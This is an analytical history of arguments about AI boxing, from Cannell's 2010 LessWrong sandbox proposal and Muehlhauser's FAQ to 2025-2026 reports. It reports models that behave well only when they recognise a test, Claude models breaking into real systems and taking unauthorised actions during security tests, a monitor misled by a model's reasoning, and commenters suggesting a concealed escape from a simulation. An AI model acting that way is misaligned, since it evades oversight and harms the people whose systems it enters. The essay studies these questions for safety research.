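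This counts against the strong reading of the 2008 essay, that a capable question answerer must pursue goals in the world. It doesn't show whether a superintelligence would have to, and developers now also train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, which is more likely to produce something that behaves as if it had goals. People still disagree about this. In November 2025, Keith Henson forwarded Eric Drexler's essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* to a successor of the Extropians list (Henson 2025). Drexler argues that our intuitions about intelligence mislead us because every intelligence we have known evolved biologically. Yudkowsky had made much the same argument in 2001 against people who expected AIs to be selfish, and in 2008 against people who expected them to be harmless.

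Yudkowsky's point about badly chosen standards has held up better. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to one of its ChatGPT models because it had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. The model caused this problem through its answers alone, without acting in the world. Chat models also lack the transparent display Karnofsky described. They can explain their answers fluently, but an explanation is more text from the same model and may not describe how it reached the answer.

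Events have gone against Karnofsky's view of how people would behave. OpenAI announced in March 2023 that ChatGPT would be able to browse the web, run code and use other companies' services. In the same month, about two weeks after the company released its GPT-4 model, the developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT. This program prompted the model for the next step towards a goal, carried it out and then repeated the process. That is almost exactly Tallinn's "master" program. It worked badly and often got stuck in loops. Within days someone gave a version of it the goal of destroying humanity, and it looked up nuclear weapons and posted on Twitter. Nobody involved could have been very confident that this kind of program was safe. They could try it because the model was too weak to do much harm.

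Companies later built the loop into their products and trained models for it. AI laboratories now use such agents to write much of their own software, as Tallinn expected. Driverless taxis plan routes, as the map program does, and then drive them.

Tyler and Tallinn gave the commercial reason. An assistant that books the flight or fixes the program saves more time than one that explains how. Gwern Branwen added a second reason in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016): acting also makes an AI better at answering questions. A system that can choose what to look up, run a calculation or test its own work will answer better than one limited to fixed data. OpenAI's Deep Research, released in February 2025, for example, may spend up to half an hour searching and reading before it answers a user's question. Yudkowsky had said that answering hard questions would lead an AI to acquire information.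 Deep Research does this, although its developers decided to allow it.

The record therefore supports the institute's side on where tools would lead, but mainly for the reasons that Tyler, Legg and Tallinn gave and much less for the one in the essay. Karnofsky was right that powerful AI could start as a tool and that programmers could separate planning from acting. Claude Code, a programming agent that Anthropic released in 2025, normally shows the user a risky command and waits for approval before running it. Users who find this tedious can turn the requests off with a setting that Anthropic labels as dangerous.

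## A sandbox proposal on LessWrong and how it was answered (2010)

In *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* (2010), Jacob Cannell, who had recently joined LessWrong, proposed raising a community of human-like AIs in a simulated world. Unlike an AI in an ordinary box, they would not know they were confined. They would believe they were human and have no reason to look for a way out. Readers downvoted the post so heavily that Cannell lost all his karma, the score that LessWrong users earn from each other's votes. Some commenters dismissed the idea in a line or two, while others argued with the design in detail.

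### The simulated world

Cannell described the plan as "the Matrix in reverse" and compared it to *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who doesn't know that his home town is a television set. The AIs would have a design loosely based on the human brain and at first differ from people mainly in speed. He expected that by about 2020 to 2030, computers could draw a convincing world using less computing power than the AIs' minds needed. Operators could pause or rewind this world and listen to any AI's inner monologue.

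By default the world would be consistent and free of visible flaws, and the AIs would believe only in what they found around them. Cannell considered such AIs inherently safe. Operators would influence them only through dreams, small rearrangements of events and the occasional character they controlled. In another version, the operators would play a god who works miracles, issues moral rules and promises heaven to those who please him. Cannell also thought of altering the world's science, for instance by making computers weaker than ours, so that its inhabitants would not soon invent AI themselves. But he noticed that too many changes would make the AIs less useful for the research he wanted from them, which included work on faster computers.

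He didn't expect the deception to last forever. Operators might end it once people could run their own minds on computers and think as fast as the AIs, or they might gradually "promote" the most ethical AIs out of the simulation.

Cannell wanted to remove the knowledge an AI would need to even try to persuade or trick a gatekeeper. Unlike an oracle, his AIs could have any human ambition, as long as they pursued it inside their own world.

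### The first answers

A regular who edited the site's welcome page, apparently the user orthonormal, explained the votes to Cannell. Orthonormal grouped the idea with "naive security measures that fail spectacularly against smarter-than-human general AI". Orthonormal thought Cannell, who had been on the site for less than ten days, had not had time to learn which ideas had known fatal flaws, and should have tried this one on the Open Thread, a page for casual discussion. Orthonormal also said that anyone hoping to fool a mind smarter than their own should ask whether a group of ten-year-olds could fool a brilliant, manipulative adult the same way.

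The danger in orthonormal's comparison is real, because designers can't easily tell which of their mistakes a better mind will notice. But the adult already knows what the world is like, while Cannell's AIs would have known only the simulation. The children also can't read the adult's thoughts or rewind the afternoon, as the designers could with a simulated AI. The comparison assumes a large gap in ability, which Cannell disputed. He was thinking mostly of minds about as able as very clever people, running fast, and he argued in the thread that a single vastly superior mind was a fiction, though he may well have been wrong about that.

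Cannell answered that he had already read the posts on boxing and "That Alien Message", and that his idea was different. In the story, the aliens keep sending data into the humans' world. In his simulation, information would enter only when the operators built the simulation, and after that would only flow out. He called an AI that knows about its keepers "a fundamentally different problem" from one that may not have enough information to tell whether it is in a box.

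He was right that the story doesn't count against a simulation that receives no data from outside. But the simulation in his own post didn't meet that condition, because the dreams, miracles and operator-controlled characters he described would all carry information into it.

The information the operators put in at the start is a bigger problem. A world copied from Earth would contain human history and psychology, computers, and presumably the philosophical argument that we may be living in a simulation ourselves. Cannell found that argument convincing and thought that we probably are. An AI that reasoned as he did would reach the same conclusion about itself and would be correct. He replied that nobody inside could discover much about the world outside. But the inhabitants of a copied Earth could reasonably guess that the outside world resembles theirs and that the people running the simulation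 resemble people they know, and they would be right. The operators could avoid this problem only by inventing a world instead of copying Earth.

Some readers of the post reacted much as such an AI might. One admitted to wondering whether we should hack our way out of our own universe, and warned anyone whose first reaction had been the same that the answer was no, because whoever runs it would delete us for trying. Another user corrected this to "not yet" and recommended thinking it over quietly while saying harmless things in public. They were probably joking, but they were in the position Cannell wanted for his AIs, and one blog post had been enough to start them discussing a concealed escape.

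After Cannell's reply, orthonormal apologised for assuming the post was Cannell's first and gave a proper argument. He argued that a world meant to seem undesigned must grow from very simple beginnings, since anything more complicated would suggest a designer, and one of limited ability. Simulating it from there to a civilisation would take far too much computation, and the inhabitants could find traces of any shortcut. A fake god would pose a similar problem, because an all-powerful being would be unlikely to program sloppily. Cannell answered that the simulation could start only a few generations back, with simpler programs playing most of the people. He wrote that the AIs might be able to find the traces but would not necessarily do so.

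He then asked how orthonormal knew that our own world wasn't simulated. In reply, orthonormal claimed only to be confident of not living in a simulation written by "agents who are dumber than me". Someone asked whether that included agents with really fast computers. orthonormal agreed that it did not, and limited the claim to worlds where computation takes noticeable resources. This was a substantial concession, because it meant that duller designers with enough computing power might fool a cleverer mind. The remaining objection was about the resources required.

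Two other replies had less to do with the proposal. In one, a commenter liked the sandbox as an extra precaution but assumed that the AI would talk its creators into releasing it, because "humans are not secure", words Yudkowsky had used on his AI-Box page. Cannell pointed out that an AI that doesn't believe in creators has nobody to persuade. The standard reply would apply again if the AI became suspicious, but the commenter hadn't argued that this would happen.

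Another commenter wrote that the votes reflected a view that somebody ought to state openly, which was that LessWrong was about human rationality and people should take their ideas on Friendly AI to other forums, preferably with links back to LessWrong for the background. Some users worried that this would split the community. Another compared the site to a British science fiction convention whose programme had filled up with items that fans enjoyed but that were unrelated to science fiction. Cannell accepted the point. The objection had no bearing on whether the plan would work, and the rule was an odd one for a site that recommended "That Alien Message".

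### What escape requires

Cannell defined a "mind prison" as a simulated world so detailed and consistent that AIs up to a certain level of intelligence would be extremely unlikely to form true beliefs about the world outside. He added in parentheses that an AI would need such beliefs to escape. One commenter objected that this claim was unjustified and that the plan depended on it. In The Truman Show, for example, Truman acts before he has worked out the truth. He notices that something is wrong and pushes at it until the illusion collapses.

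Cannell replied with the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent built on Solomonoff's method of prediction. He regarded AIXI as the upper limit of intelligence. If AIXI were inside the video game Pac-Man, the rules of the game would explain everything it observed. A longer explanation, in which apes evolve into humans who build computers and write Pac-Man, would fit the observations no better, so AIXI would favour the rules alone. Cannell thought it provable that AIXI could never escape.

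The example shows that even an ideal reasoner may be unable to confirm the truth about its world. An AI might still get out, because it could start testing its surroundings on a mere suspicion, and a fault in the simulation could give its actions unintended effects. Another commenter noted that if people were playing the game, AIXI could learn about them from how they played. Cannell's rule about one-way information would prevent this, but it would also mean that people couldn't play.

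The same commenter doubted that anyone could build a good enough simulation. The commenter argued that video games look realistic partly because players know they are games and accept the limits, such as not being able to build a microscope or a particle collider. Curious AIs would want to build them, and would think faster than the people patching the gaps. Cannell called this "the most cogent reply yet". He answered that an eye takes in a limited amount of information per second, whether it is looking at a table or through a telescope, so the computer only has to fill in what somebody is looking at. He added that a dreaming brain creates a convincing world without any extra machinery.

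Scientists are harder to satisfy than dreamers, though, because each new experimental result has to fit with every earlier one. The computer therefore needs either the real laws of physics or a complete and consistent substitute.

The choice between an accurate simulation and an invented world matters a great deal because Cannell wanted to use the AIs' inventions. The sceptic about video games also argued that a cure for cancer developed in a world unlike ours would probably not work here. People would have to test and adjust everything, which would waste the AIs' speed. An accurate simulation would give useful results, but the AIs could learn a lot about our universe from it. They would learn little about our universe from an invented world, but their discoveries might be true only there. Another reader compared the plan to using a key locked inside a box to open the box, since anyone who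 could build such a world, and minds to live in it, would have little left to learn from running it.

One user asked whether Cannell realised that he was proposing to put "an entire civilization into a jar for economic gain". Cannell admitted that he hadn't considered the moral implications, and said there would probably be much simpler ways to make an AI safe enough. He had already called the sandbox an additional safeguard that developers could combine with others, which made it sound less ambitious than orthonormal had taken it to be in the first reply.

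The most constructive comment came from someone who thought boxing had many problems. The commenter wrote that LessWrong should perhaps compare better and worse boxes instead of dismissing them all, because people arrive at the idea so often and "it seems likely that somebody is going to try it". The commenter also asked for a way to measure how complex the AIs had become, signs that they suspected something, and an automatic freeze that didn't depend on a human noticing. Cannell proposed simple software that would turn the AIs' thoughts into text and index it like web pages, so that one operator could watch many minds. He recognized that a monitor as complex as the AIs would defeat the purpose. AI companies now monitor language models in a similar way, using other models to read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts.

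### Sending newcomers to the texts

Cannell's post convinced orthonormal that the welcome page needed a more prominent warning. LessWrong also ran welcome threads, where new members introduced themselves. The threads from 2012 to 2017 linked to "That Alien Message" among a few posts that people could enjoy without previous reading. *Welcome to Less Wrong! (July 2012)* (2012) also recommended an essay on the Allais paradox (a puzzle about how people choose between gambles) and most posts with a score of 50 or more.

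The welcome text asked people who wanted to discuss a particular topic to raise it there first and find out what others had already said, which was a gentler way to learn than losing all their karma. But the list recommended "That Alien Message" as a good read without mentioning boxing. Cannell's case shows that somebody could read the story carefully and still have a proposal it didn't cover.

In another exchange, a newcomer was helping to build a small self-improving program that would translate instructions into code. They thought it posed no danger because it only matched inputs with outputs, then realised that it might in theory hide a copy of itself in a user's program. A regular replied, "You haven't heard of the AI Box Experiment yet", and added that this was only one way for the plan to fail. The AI-Box page was a poor choice because the newcomer had just thought of a danger that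 didn't involve persuading anyone.

The newcomer then asked why such a program would try to leave its box, and whether its makers could simply give it the goal of staying there. The first question got the usual answer, that more resources help with almost any goal. The closest thing to an answer to the second was a general comment that safety means building an AI with the right goals, not relying on a list of prohibitions. Nobody explained what would go wrong if the AI's goal were to stay in the box, although that is an obvious thing to try.

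Another newcomer complained that regulars voted people down for not knowing enough about subjects such as AI. The standard advice was to read the Sequences, but this user called that a "HUGE investment" and wanted a short list of selections on the main topics. Stuart Armstrong, the Oxford researcher who had written about oracles, asked for a similar "warning pack" for AI makers. Such a pack could be useful for dangers that nearly every design shares. But people building an AI have a particular design in mind and are likely to ask, as Cannell did, whether a general warning applies to it.

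### The 2022 essay

Cannell stayed on LessWrong, where his 2015 essay "The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine", on a subject he had argued about at length in the 2010 thread, received 188 points. In September 2022 he returned to the sandbox idea with *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, also known as "LOVE in a simbox". He expected deep learning, the method behind modern language models, to produce human-level AI soon. He proposed that developers build AIs with improved versions of the brain mechanisms that produce empathy and love, and test them in simulated worlds. Developers would express alignment as a set of measurable tests, then revise their designs and test again, as engineers do with other technology.

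In the 2010 proposal, the simulation's inhabitants were supposed to do research that would be useful outside it, but in the new plan they mainly had to show how they treated one another. An invented world is good enough for that, so it no longer mattered whether a cure for cancer found there would work in the real one.

Other objections from 2010 still apply. One commenter said that people are mostly friendly to those with nearly equal power, and that power corrupts. An AI that is kind to its neighbours in a simulated village may not be kind to people who can't resist it. The test also depends on the AI believing the village is real. An AI that suspects it is being tested has a reason to behave well until the test is over. Yudkowsky had the same worry in 2003 about Hibbard's happiness-seeking machines.

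The new essay received 63 points on LessWrong. In a *Blog post review* (2022), the blogger Bayesian Investor found it very interesting and thought it might have important implications, but complained that the ideas most relevant to alignment came near the end of a long-winded discussion. Many readers had probably given up before reaching them, so Bayesian Investor summarised the essay in roughly the opposite order. This criticism was much more useful than what Cannell got at first in 2010, although one friendly review doesn't show that opinion on LessWrong had changed.

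### Models that recognise tests

Cannell's plan needs AIs that have never learned about the people outside the sandbox. Language models don't meet this condition. They learn from writing that includes descriptions of how researchers test AI, so whether they can tell a test from real use is a practical question.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, and people would do so about 92 per cent of the time. Current models are far more capable, so they would probably do better.

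Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model sometimes remarked, without being asked, that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some cases. Its good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended partly on recognising them, which is the problem Cannell's sealed world was meant to prevent.

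Models also make the opposite mistake of treating a real environment as a simulation. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests after discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. More realistic tests would make it harder for a model to behave well only when it thinks someone is checking. They could also make this mistake more common, because a model that has met many convincing simulations has less reason to believe that anything it sees is real.

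## The Intelligence Explosion FAQ (2011 to 2013)

In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser wrote a FAQ for the Singularity Institute's website, the kind of short introduction that newcomers to LessWrong had been asking for. It was first called the *Singularity FAQ* and later the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*. Its answer on boxing gives three reasons to expect a box to fail, in less than 200 words. The next answer rejects added rules. Some of this reasoning had already appeared in an earlier list of objections that its writers were not proud of.

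### Sotala and McCabe's questions

Kaj Sotala, a Finnish blogger, posted *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered* in October 2007. The thirteenth objection was that people could build AIs that only give advice. Sotala answered, much as Tim Tyler would in 2008, that a company whose staff must act on an AI's advice will be slower than a rival whose AI acts for itself, and so will be strongly tempted to hand over control too. Sotala added that any handicap big enough to make an AI harmless would also make it less useful to whoever was paying for it, so somebody would eventually leave the handicap out.

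Sotala saw that competition threatens every safety measure that has a cost, including Friendliness, the one he favoured. Suppose builders could guarantee a Friendly AI by giving it a piece of "electronic cheese". That would not help if they didn't care enough to provide the cheese, or if it cost them too much.

In his third answer, he gave a slogan for the institute's whole approach, "Internal motivations, not external limitations". Other answers lacked detail. He responded to the worry that an AI might misinterpret its goals by saying that this was a technical problem that somebody needed to solve.

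Tom McCabe worked with Sotala on a longer list and posted parts of it to the SL4 mailing list in January 2008. In *Singularity Objections*, McCabe (2008) reused some of Sotala's paragraphs almost word for word, and one added passage breaks off mid-sentence. Many objections got only a one- or two-line reply, labelled "Rebuttal synopsis". For example, the reply to the complaint that AI belonged in science fiction films was that moon rockets had belonged in science fiction books until 1969.

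Sotala later said he had never been very happy with the result. He recalled that the two of them had collected many different questions but "never really managed to write very good answers". As far as he could remember, someone had actually asked each of the questions he then listed.

### Muehlhauser's FAQ

Muehlhauser went from intern to researcher to executive director of the institute in 2011. He announced his FAQ in the LessWrong post *Singularity FAQ* and thanked "Carl and Anna" for help with early drafts. Carl was presumably Carl Shulman, who supported boxing as an extra precaution. The FAQ's answer on boxing doesn't mention using it that way.

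One reader of the announcement offered a long list of corrections. The draft stated that an AI designed to minimise human suffering "would" simply kill everyone. The reader preferred "might", and Muehlhauser made the change. The answer on boxing still stated without hedging that there "will be" tremendous temptation to release the AI, and that a superintelligence "will" find far more persuasive techniques than people can imagine.

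The same reader pointed out that people can enter a FAQ at any question, so an answer should not depend on an earlier one. Muehlhauser likewise defended some repetition because each answer had its own link and not everybody would read from start to finish. The separate links made the page convenient to cite in an argument, but someone sent straight to the answer on boxing would miss the answer before it, which explains why an AI might want to get out.

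He then began a longer FAQ on Friendly AI with a few other people and asked LessWrong readers what it should cover, in *Questions for a Friendly AI FAQ*. His outline had separate questions on boxes, oracles and programming machines not to harm us. Sotala's confession about the earlier answers was one reply. Other readers asked what security a Friendly AI project would need in case its code leaked, and whether people could build an "AI Nanny" to delay the singularity. Muehlhauser was still considering a comprehensive FAQ in 2012, when he asked for questions in his *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*.

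The page MIRI describes as up to date as of 2013 is still the short one. It treats a boxed AI and an oracle as the same thing. According to a note at the bottom, the page may no longer represent the views of MIRI or Muehlhauser.

The page, the outline for the longer FAQ and the questions that Sotala passed on include no question about switching the AI off. A reader could infer from the page's list of likely AI motives why a superintelligence might resist an off switch, but not whether it would succeed. Other authors later gave direct answers.

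### Three reasons against a box

Question 4.3 is whether we could just keep the superintelligence in a box without internet access. Muehlhauser gave three reasons to suspect that this "will not work in the long run".

The AI's creators will be tempted to let it out, because it will be better able to achieve whatever goals they gave it if it has internet access and more resources.

This reason would apply even if there were only one AI project in the world. It assumes that the creators want the extra results badly enough to give up their protection. It also assumes that they believe the AI has the goals they meant to give it, since otherwise they would not want it to be more successful. But people usually build a box because they are not yet sure that it does have those goals.

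The company in Sotala's scenario was tempted because a rival might overtake it. Muehlhauser left out the rival, which makes the argument simpler but weaker. A project with no competitors could study its AI for years while using the answers that came through the narrow channel. If its staff got impatient, a rule requiring several people to agree to any release would help.

Muehlhauser wrote that preliminary experiments with box games "do not inspire confidence", and that a superintelligence would be much more persuasive than anything we can imagine.

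The experiments are the AI-box games, though Muehlhauser didn't say how many had been played or who had won. This reason also applies only to a single box, and only if its gatekeeper both talks with the AI and can release it. The argument assumes that the AI will try to get out, which Muehlhauser argues for elsewhere on the page.

According to the Intelligence Explosion FAQ, the first superintelligence won't stay the only one, because rival laboratories and people programming on their own will need somewhere between weeks and decades to build another, and more will follow. The FAQ adds that nobody can hope to contain them all when hundreds of people are building them for different purposes.

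This is the only one of the three that considers more than one group building AI. Like Yudkowsky's 1998 point about less scrupulous groups, it applies even if the first box has no faults. But weeks to decades is a very wide range. A few weeks might not be enough to do anything useful with a boxed AI, while in twenty years its owners could study it thoroughly and governments could agree on rules for the other builders.

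The spread argument also assumes that nobody will stop the later builders. If that is true, it is as bad for Friendly AI as for boxes, because giving one AI good goals does not improve the goals of the hundred that follow. Sotala's remark about the cheese had allowed for this. For the argument to favour Friendly AI, Muehlhauser also needed to assume that a Friendly superintelligence would be free to act in the world and would prevent dangerous rivals or protect people from them. The page comes close to this when it says that a superintelligence could deal with other threats to humanity better than people can. But this is a large assumption that should be stated explicitly, because it means giving one AI the power to police everyone else's.

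Without that premise, spread is a reason to restrain the builders. Two of the questions Sotala passed on were about such restraint. One was a proposal for a "transparent society" in which nobody could develop AI illicitly, and the other was whether the American government would step in. The 2013 page has no question on either.

The phrase "in the long run" matters because a box could still work for a year even if all three reasons are correct. That might be enough for a temporary measure like the one James Rogers proposed.

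### Rules on top of goals and inside them

Question 4.4 is whether we can just program the superintelligence not to harm us. Muehlhauser distinguished two ways of doing this that people who propose rules often confuse.

In one, the AI has some goal, and a separate mechanism, such as a filter on its actions or a censor on its plans, blocks harmful ways of pursuing it. Muehlhauser called these constraints "nearly certain to fail", because they "pit human design skills against superintelligence". The AI would see the filter as an obstacle and might delete the filter's code. If its designers added another constraint to prevent that, the AI could build a new machine without the constraint or trick people into removing it. This is close to Yudkowsky's Adversarial Swamp of 2001.

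The answer considers a single AI and assumes, without argument, that the AI is already superintelligent when it first encounters the filter and that it can reach the filter or get around it. A filter in the AI's own code is a poor barrier if the AI can rewrite that code. It is less obvious that the AI could defeat a filter on a separate machine that it can't inspect, at least until it is much more capable than the people who built the filter.

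The other way is to put the constraint inside the AI's goals, so that it wants to avoid harm. Such an AI would have no reason to remove the constraint. Muehlhauser objected that nobody knows how to define harm. If programmers define it as pain, the AI could rewire people so that they feel none. If they define it as thwarting people's desires, the AI could rewire the desires. A list of forbidden actions wouldn't work either, because it would never end, like a cake recipe that tells the cook not to use avocados, a toaster, vegetables and everything else that doesn't belong.

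The recipe illustrates well why prohibitions don't tell an AI what to do. But a rule against avocados is useful to a cook who already has a decent recipe and a guest who is allergic to them. Prohibitions work when the rest of the plan is roughly sound, but they work badly against a powerful search for the nearest option missing from the list. Muehlhauser assumed a search of that kind, and he also assumed that the AI would follow its definition literally, whatever its designers had hoped for.

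Readers of the announcement argued about the example of rewired desires. One objected that people want to keep the desires they have, so an AI that must not thwart human desires couldn't rewire them. The reply was that this wish would be "no match" for a superintelligence with complete knowledge of neuroscience. The objector responded, correctly, that people's ability to defend themselves was irrelevant, because the AI would have to break its own constraint. The reply would have been fair for a filter, which an AI might want to defeat, but the objection was about a constraint that the AI itself cared about.

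Muehlhauser rewrote the answer for clarity but kept the disputed sentence. Another reader then defended that sentence much better by asking whose desires count, and when.

- The AI might judge each possible future by the desires of the people living in it. It would then do well to create people who are easy to satisfy, and it wouldn't matter that nobody today wants to become one of them.
- It might use the desires that people have on the day it starts. In that case they get what they want now for the rest of time, even if they would later have changed their minds.
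- It might update its goal as people's desires change. But today's version of the AI judges every plan by today's desires, and a future AI with an updated goal would steer the world somewhere else. Today's version therefore has a reason to remove the updating mechanism, which leads back to fixed desires.

The objector thought that keeping people's desires fixed would thwart one of them, the desire to be able to change one's mind. The other reader replied, "You've pitted a restriction against the AI's ingenuity", and said that the AI could then look for a way to change people's minds that didn't count as tampering, such as ordinary but extraordinarily convincing conversation.

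This is a stronger argument than the one in the FAQ. It shows that an AI can also end up working against a constraint built into its goals if the wording is slightly wrong. This is a problem for the institute's own plan too, because designers of a Friendly AI would also have to state human values precisely, and a superintelligence would search that statement for gaps just as thoroughly. The FAQ doesn't include this argument, and its passage on pain and desires still ends with "And so on".

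### Isolation in the 2026 tests

The AI systems of 2026 are not the superintelligences Muehlhauser was writing about, but people now put capable AI systems in isolated environments, and the isolation has sometimes failed. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic examined four such failures, in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test environments and left the connection open.

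The boxes failed because of an ordinary mistake, which is not among Muehlhauser's three reasons. Nobody was tempted to release these models, and no model persuaded a gatekeeper to do anything. The mistake was also hard to notice. One of the incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found its records only in August, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed them. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

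The models' motives don't match the FAQ's picture of an AI fighting its restraints. They kept to their assigned exercises, and Anthropic found no sign that they were pursuing other goals, hiding what they did or trying to evade oversight. One stopped its attack when it realised its surroundings were real, though reruns suggested this was partly luck. An AI can therefore do harm outside a box without wanting to be free, if the box is not secure and the AI's task takes it outside. The incidents are not evidence of whether a superintelligence would behave as well as these models or worse.

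Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That supports the case for boxing present-day AI. But deliberate isolation can fail too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment earlier that July.

The evidence on temptation is more mixed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately connected it. Access presumably made the test better, which is the kind of advantage Muehlhauser had in mind. Companies connected their chat models to the internet for a similar advantage. But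 they thought they could manage those systems, so we can't infer from this whether they would connect one that they believed could overpower them.

The assessment also provides a small test of Muehlhauser's argument against filters. Anthropic checked whether its monitoring software would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. New monitors that can block a model while it works caught this sort of behaviour reliably. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious case, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation. So a filter can work well against a capable model that isn't trying to defeat it, though such a model can also mislead a filter without any sign that it means to. "Nearly certain to fail" is much too strong for systems like these, but it may still be right for a superintelligence that sees the filter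 as an obstacle.

Anthropic also simulated one incident. In the simulation, Claude Mythos 5, the model from the most serious case, took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Combining the two sides of the old argument, the company concluded that isolation is one necessary layer among several, but that a model ought to behave well when the other layers fail.

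### How quickly others catch up

Muehlhauser's claim about spread is easier to check, because analysts now measure how far followers are behind the leaders. The clearest cases are open-weight models, which nobody can box again after release because anyone can download and run them.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models lagged the best proprietary models in reaching the same scores. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own capabilities index.

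The answer depends partly on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be more accurate. A company that keeps its best model to itself could also have a longer lead than these comparisons show.

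Even so, the gap is months, much closer to Muehlhauser's "weeks" than to his "decades". If someone had perfectly boxed the best proprietary model of early September 2026, anyone could still have downloaded a model with a similar score by December. The spread argument is the strongest of the three for the AI we have now.

Whether the spread argument would hold for superintelligence depends on whether there is an intelligence explosion. If AI improves gradually, three months is too short to learn much from a boxed system before others have one like it, but if AI improves explosively, three months could be a decisive lead. An AI that thinks a million times faster than a person, as in Yudkowsky's example from 2007, would do about 255,000 years of thinking in 93 days. The argument is therefore more convincing in the gradual world that Robin Hanson expected than in the world that the FAQ is about.

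The figures also cover a period in which developers have been free to publish their models. Governments might not allow this for a system they considered dangerous, so the measured gap can't predict what the gap would be under such restrictions.

### A sentence about human design

Muehlhauser returned to the contest between human design and superintelligence in *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), which he wrote with Nick Bostrom for *Think*, a philosophy journal for general readers. They considered the proposal to confine a dangerous AI, for example by denying it internet access, and replied that such solutions "would pit human intelligence against superhuman intelligence" and that "we shouldn't be confident the former would prevail".

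The article applies the FAQ's sentence about filters and censors inside an AI's code to boxes, and draws a more modest conclusion. The FAQ called failure nearly certain and said that relying on humans to out-think a superintelligence "is not a viable solution". The article only advises against confidence, which is much easier to defend because one plausible way for a box to fail is enough to support it.

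The two sides need not start equal, but the wording still makes restraint sound like a fair fight that the cleverer side naturally wins. A good club player can often beat a grandmaster who starts the game without a queen. Similarly, people who build a box choose what the AI can see, how fast it runs and when it stops, all before it exists. Nobody knows whether this advantage is large enough against a superintelligence, and the sentence doesn't help readers estimate it. The chess comparison is also limited, because a player who loses can play again, while people who lose control of a superintelligence may not get another chance.

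Muehlhauser and Bostrom improved on the FAQ in other ways. They left out the box games and cited an academic paper on oracles by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom. They also made the spread argument more carefully, saying that confinement "may only delay AI risk without preventing it". They reasoned that other teams would probably be close behind and might be less cautious, and that governments might race to be first. This gave reasons why later builders would be dangerous, while the FAQ had considered only their number.

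They added in brackets that confinement could be a useful extra precaution while people develop safe AI. Later in the article they listed questions for their two institutes, including whether researchers could develop safe confinement methods for powerful AIs and whether they could build an advanced question-answering AI that lacks a superintelligent agent's dangerous abilities. Someone who proposed a box and followed a link to the FAQ would have learned that boxing wouldn't work in the long run, but not that its author considered confinement a research problem.

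## The LessWrong wiki page on AI boxing and the one-line summaries

Muehlhauser's FAQ gave three reasons to expect a box to fail. The LessWrong wiki's page on boxing gives mainly one, persuasion, and introduces it with a claim about what people generally believe.

A LessWrong user set up the wiki with newcomers in mind. In *Rationalist wiki, redux*, this user called the site "very likely impenetrable" to them and hoped to build a collection of useful definitions and links. Another post, *Wiki clean up project*, said the aim was to keep most of the content in LessWrong's posts and use the wiki only to summarise and refer to them. So readers can expect a wiki page to direct them to a full argument rather than make one.

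### "Not regarded as likely"

LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)* defines boxing as attempts, experiments or proposals to isolate a powerful AI, leaving it only limited communication with a "human liaison". It then lists two challenges: preventing the AI from interacting with the world, and preventing it from convincing you to let it out. Separating these is useful because a gatekeeper who never gives in doesn't help if the AI is connected to the internet.

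The page describes the usual proposal as the belief that even an unfriendly AI will be harmless as long as it is isolated. Some newcomers believed this. But Rogers wanted temporary limits and Cannell wanted one safeguard among several, and neither claimed that a box makes every AI harmless.

The page then states that it is "not regarded as likely" that people can, in the long term, box an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can handle the full range of tasks people can. The wording implies that most people agree, but the sentence has no citation and doesn't specify who or how many they are. They could be the Singularity Institute's staff, LessWrong's users or experts in computer security, and a newcomer might well assume all of them. If the page had attributed the opinion to Yudkowsky, a reader could have looked up his reasons and checked whether he still held it.

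The editors may have been reporting an opinion that researchers held but had not published. In May 2012 Muehlhauser wrote in *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki* that most research on AI risk existed only in the "brains and Google docs" of people like Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Shulman and Armstrong. But nearly all the colleagues Shulman had talked to about boxing supported it in some form. People can support a box as a precaution and still expect it to fail eventually, so the wiki's sentence may be accurate. However, it omits their support for boxing, which is the part of their opinion that would matter most to someone deciding whether to build a box.

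LessWrong's users may have been harsher. One of them defended boxing against two views they considered common on the site: that it is logically impossible, and that it is harder or more likely to fail than Friendly AI. They imagined 100 people stopping the AI after every step and spending a year studying its thoughts, while further layers of people watched the team. The user admitted that the first builders of a rapidly improving AI probably wouldn't be so careful. An AI that takes one step a year would also be of little use.

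The wiki bases its verdict on the claim that an AGI "might be a superintelligence" and so "could" persuade someone to free it. These possibilities don't show that escape is likely. If there is an even chance that the boxed AI is superintelligent, and an even chance that a superintelligence would persuade its gatekeeper, the box would withstand persuasion three times out of four. The phrase "in the long term" helps the argument, since both chances should grow with time, but the page doesn't specify how long that is.

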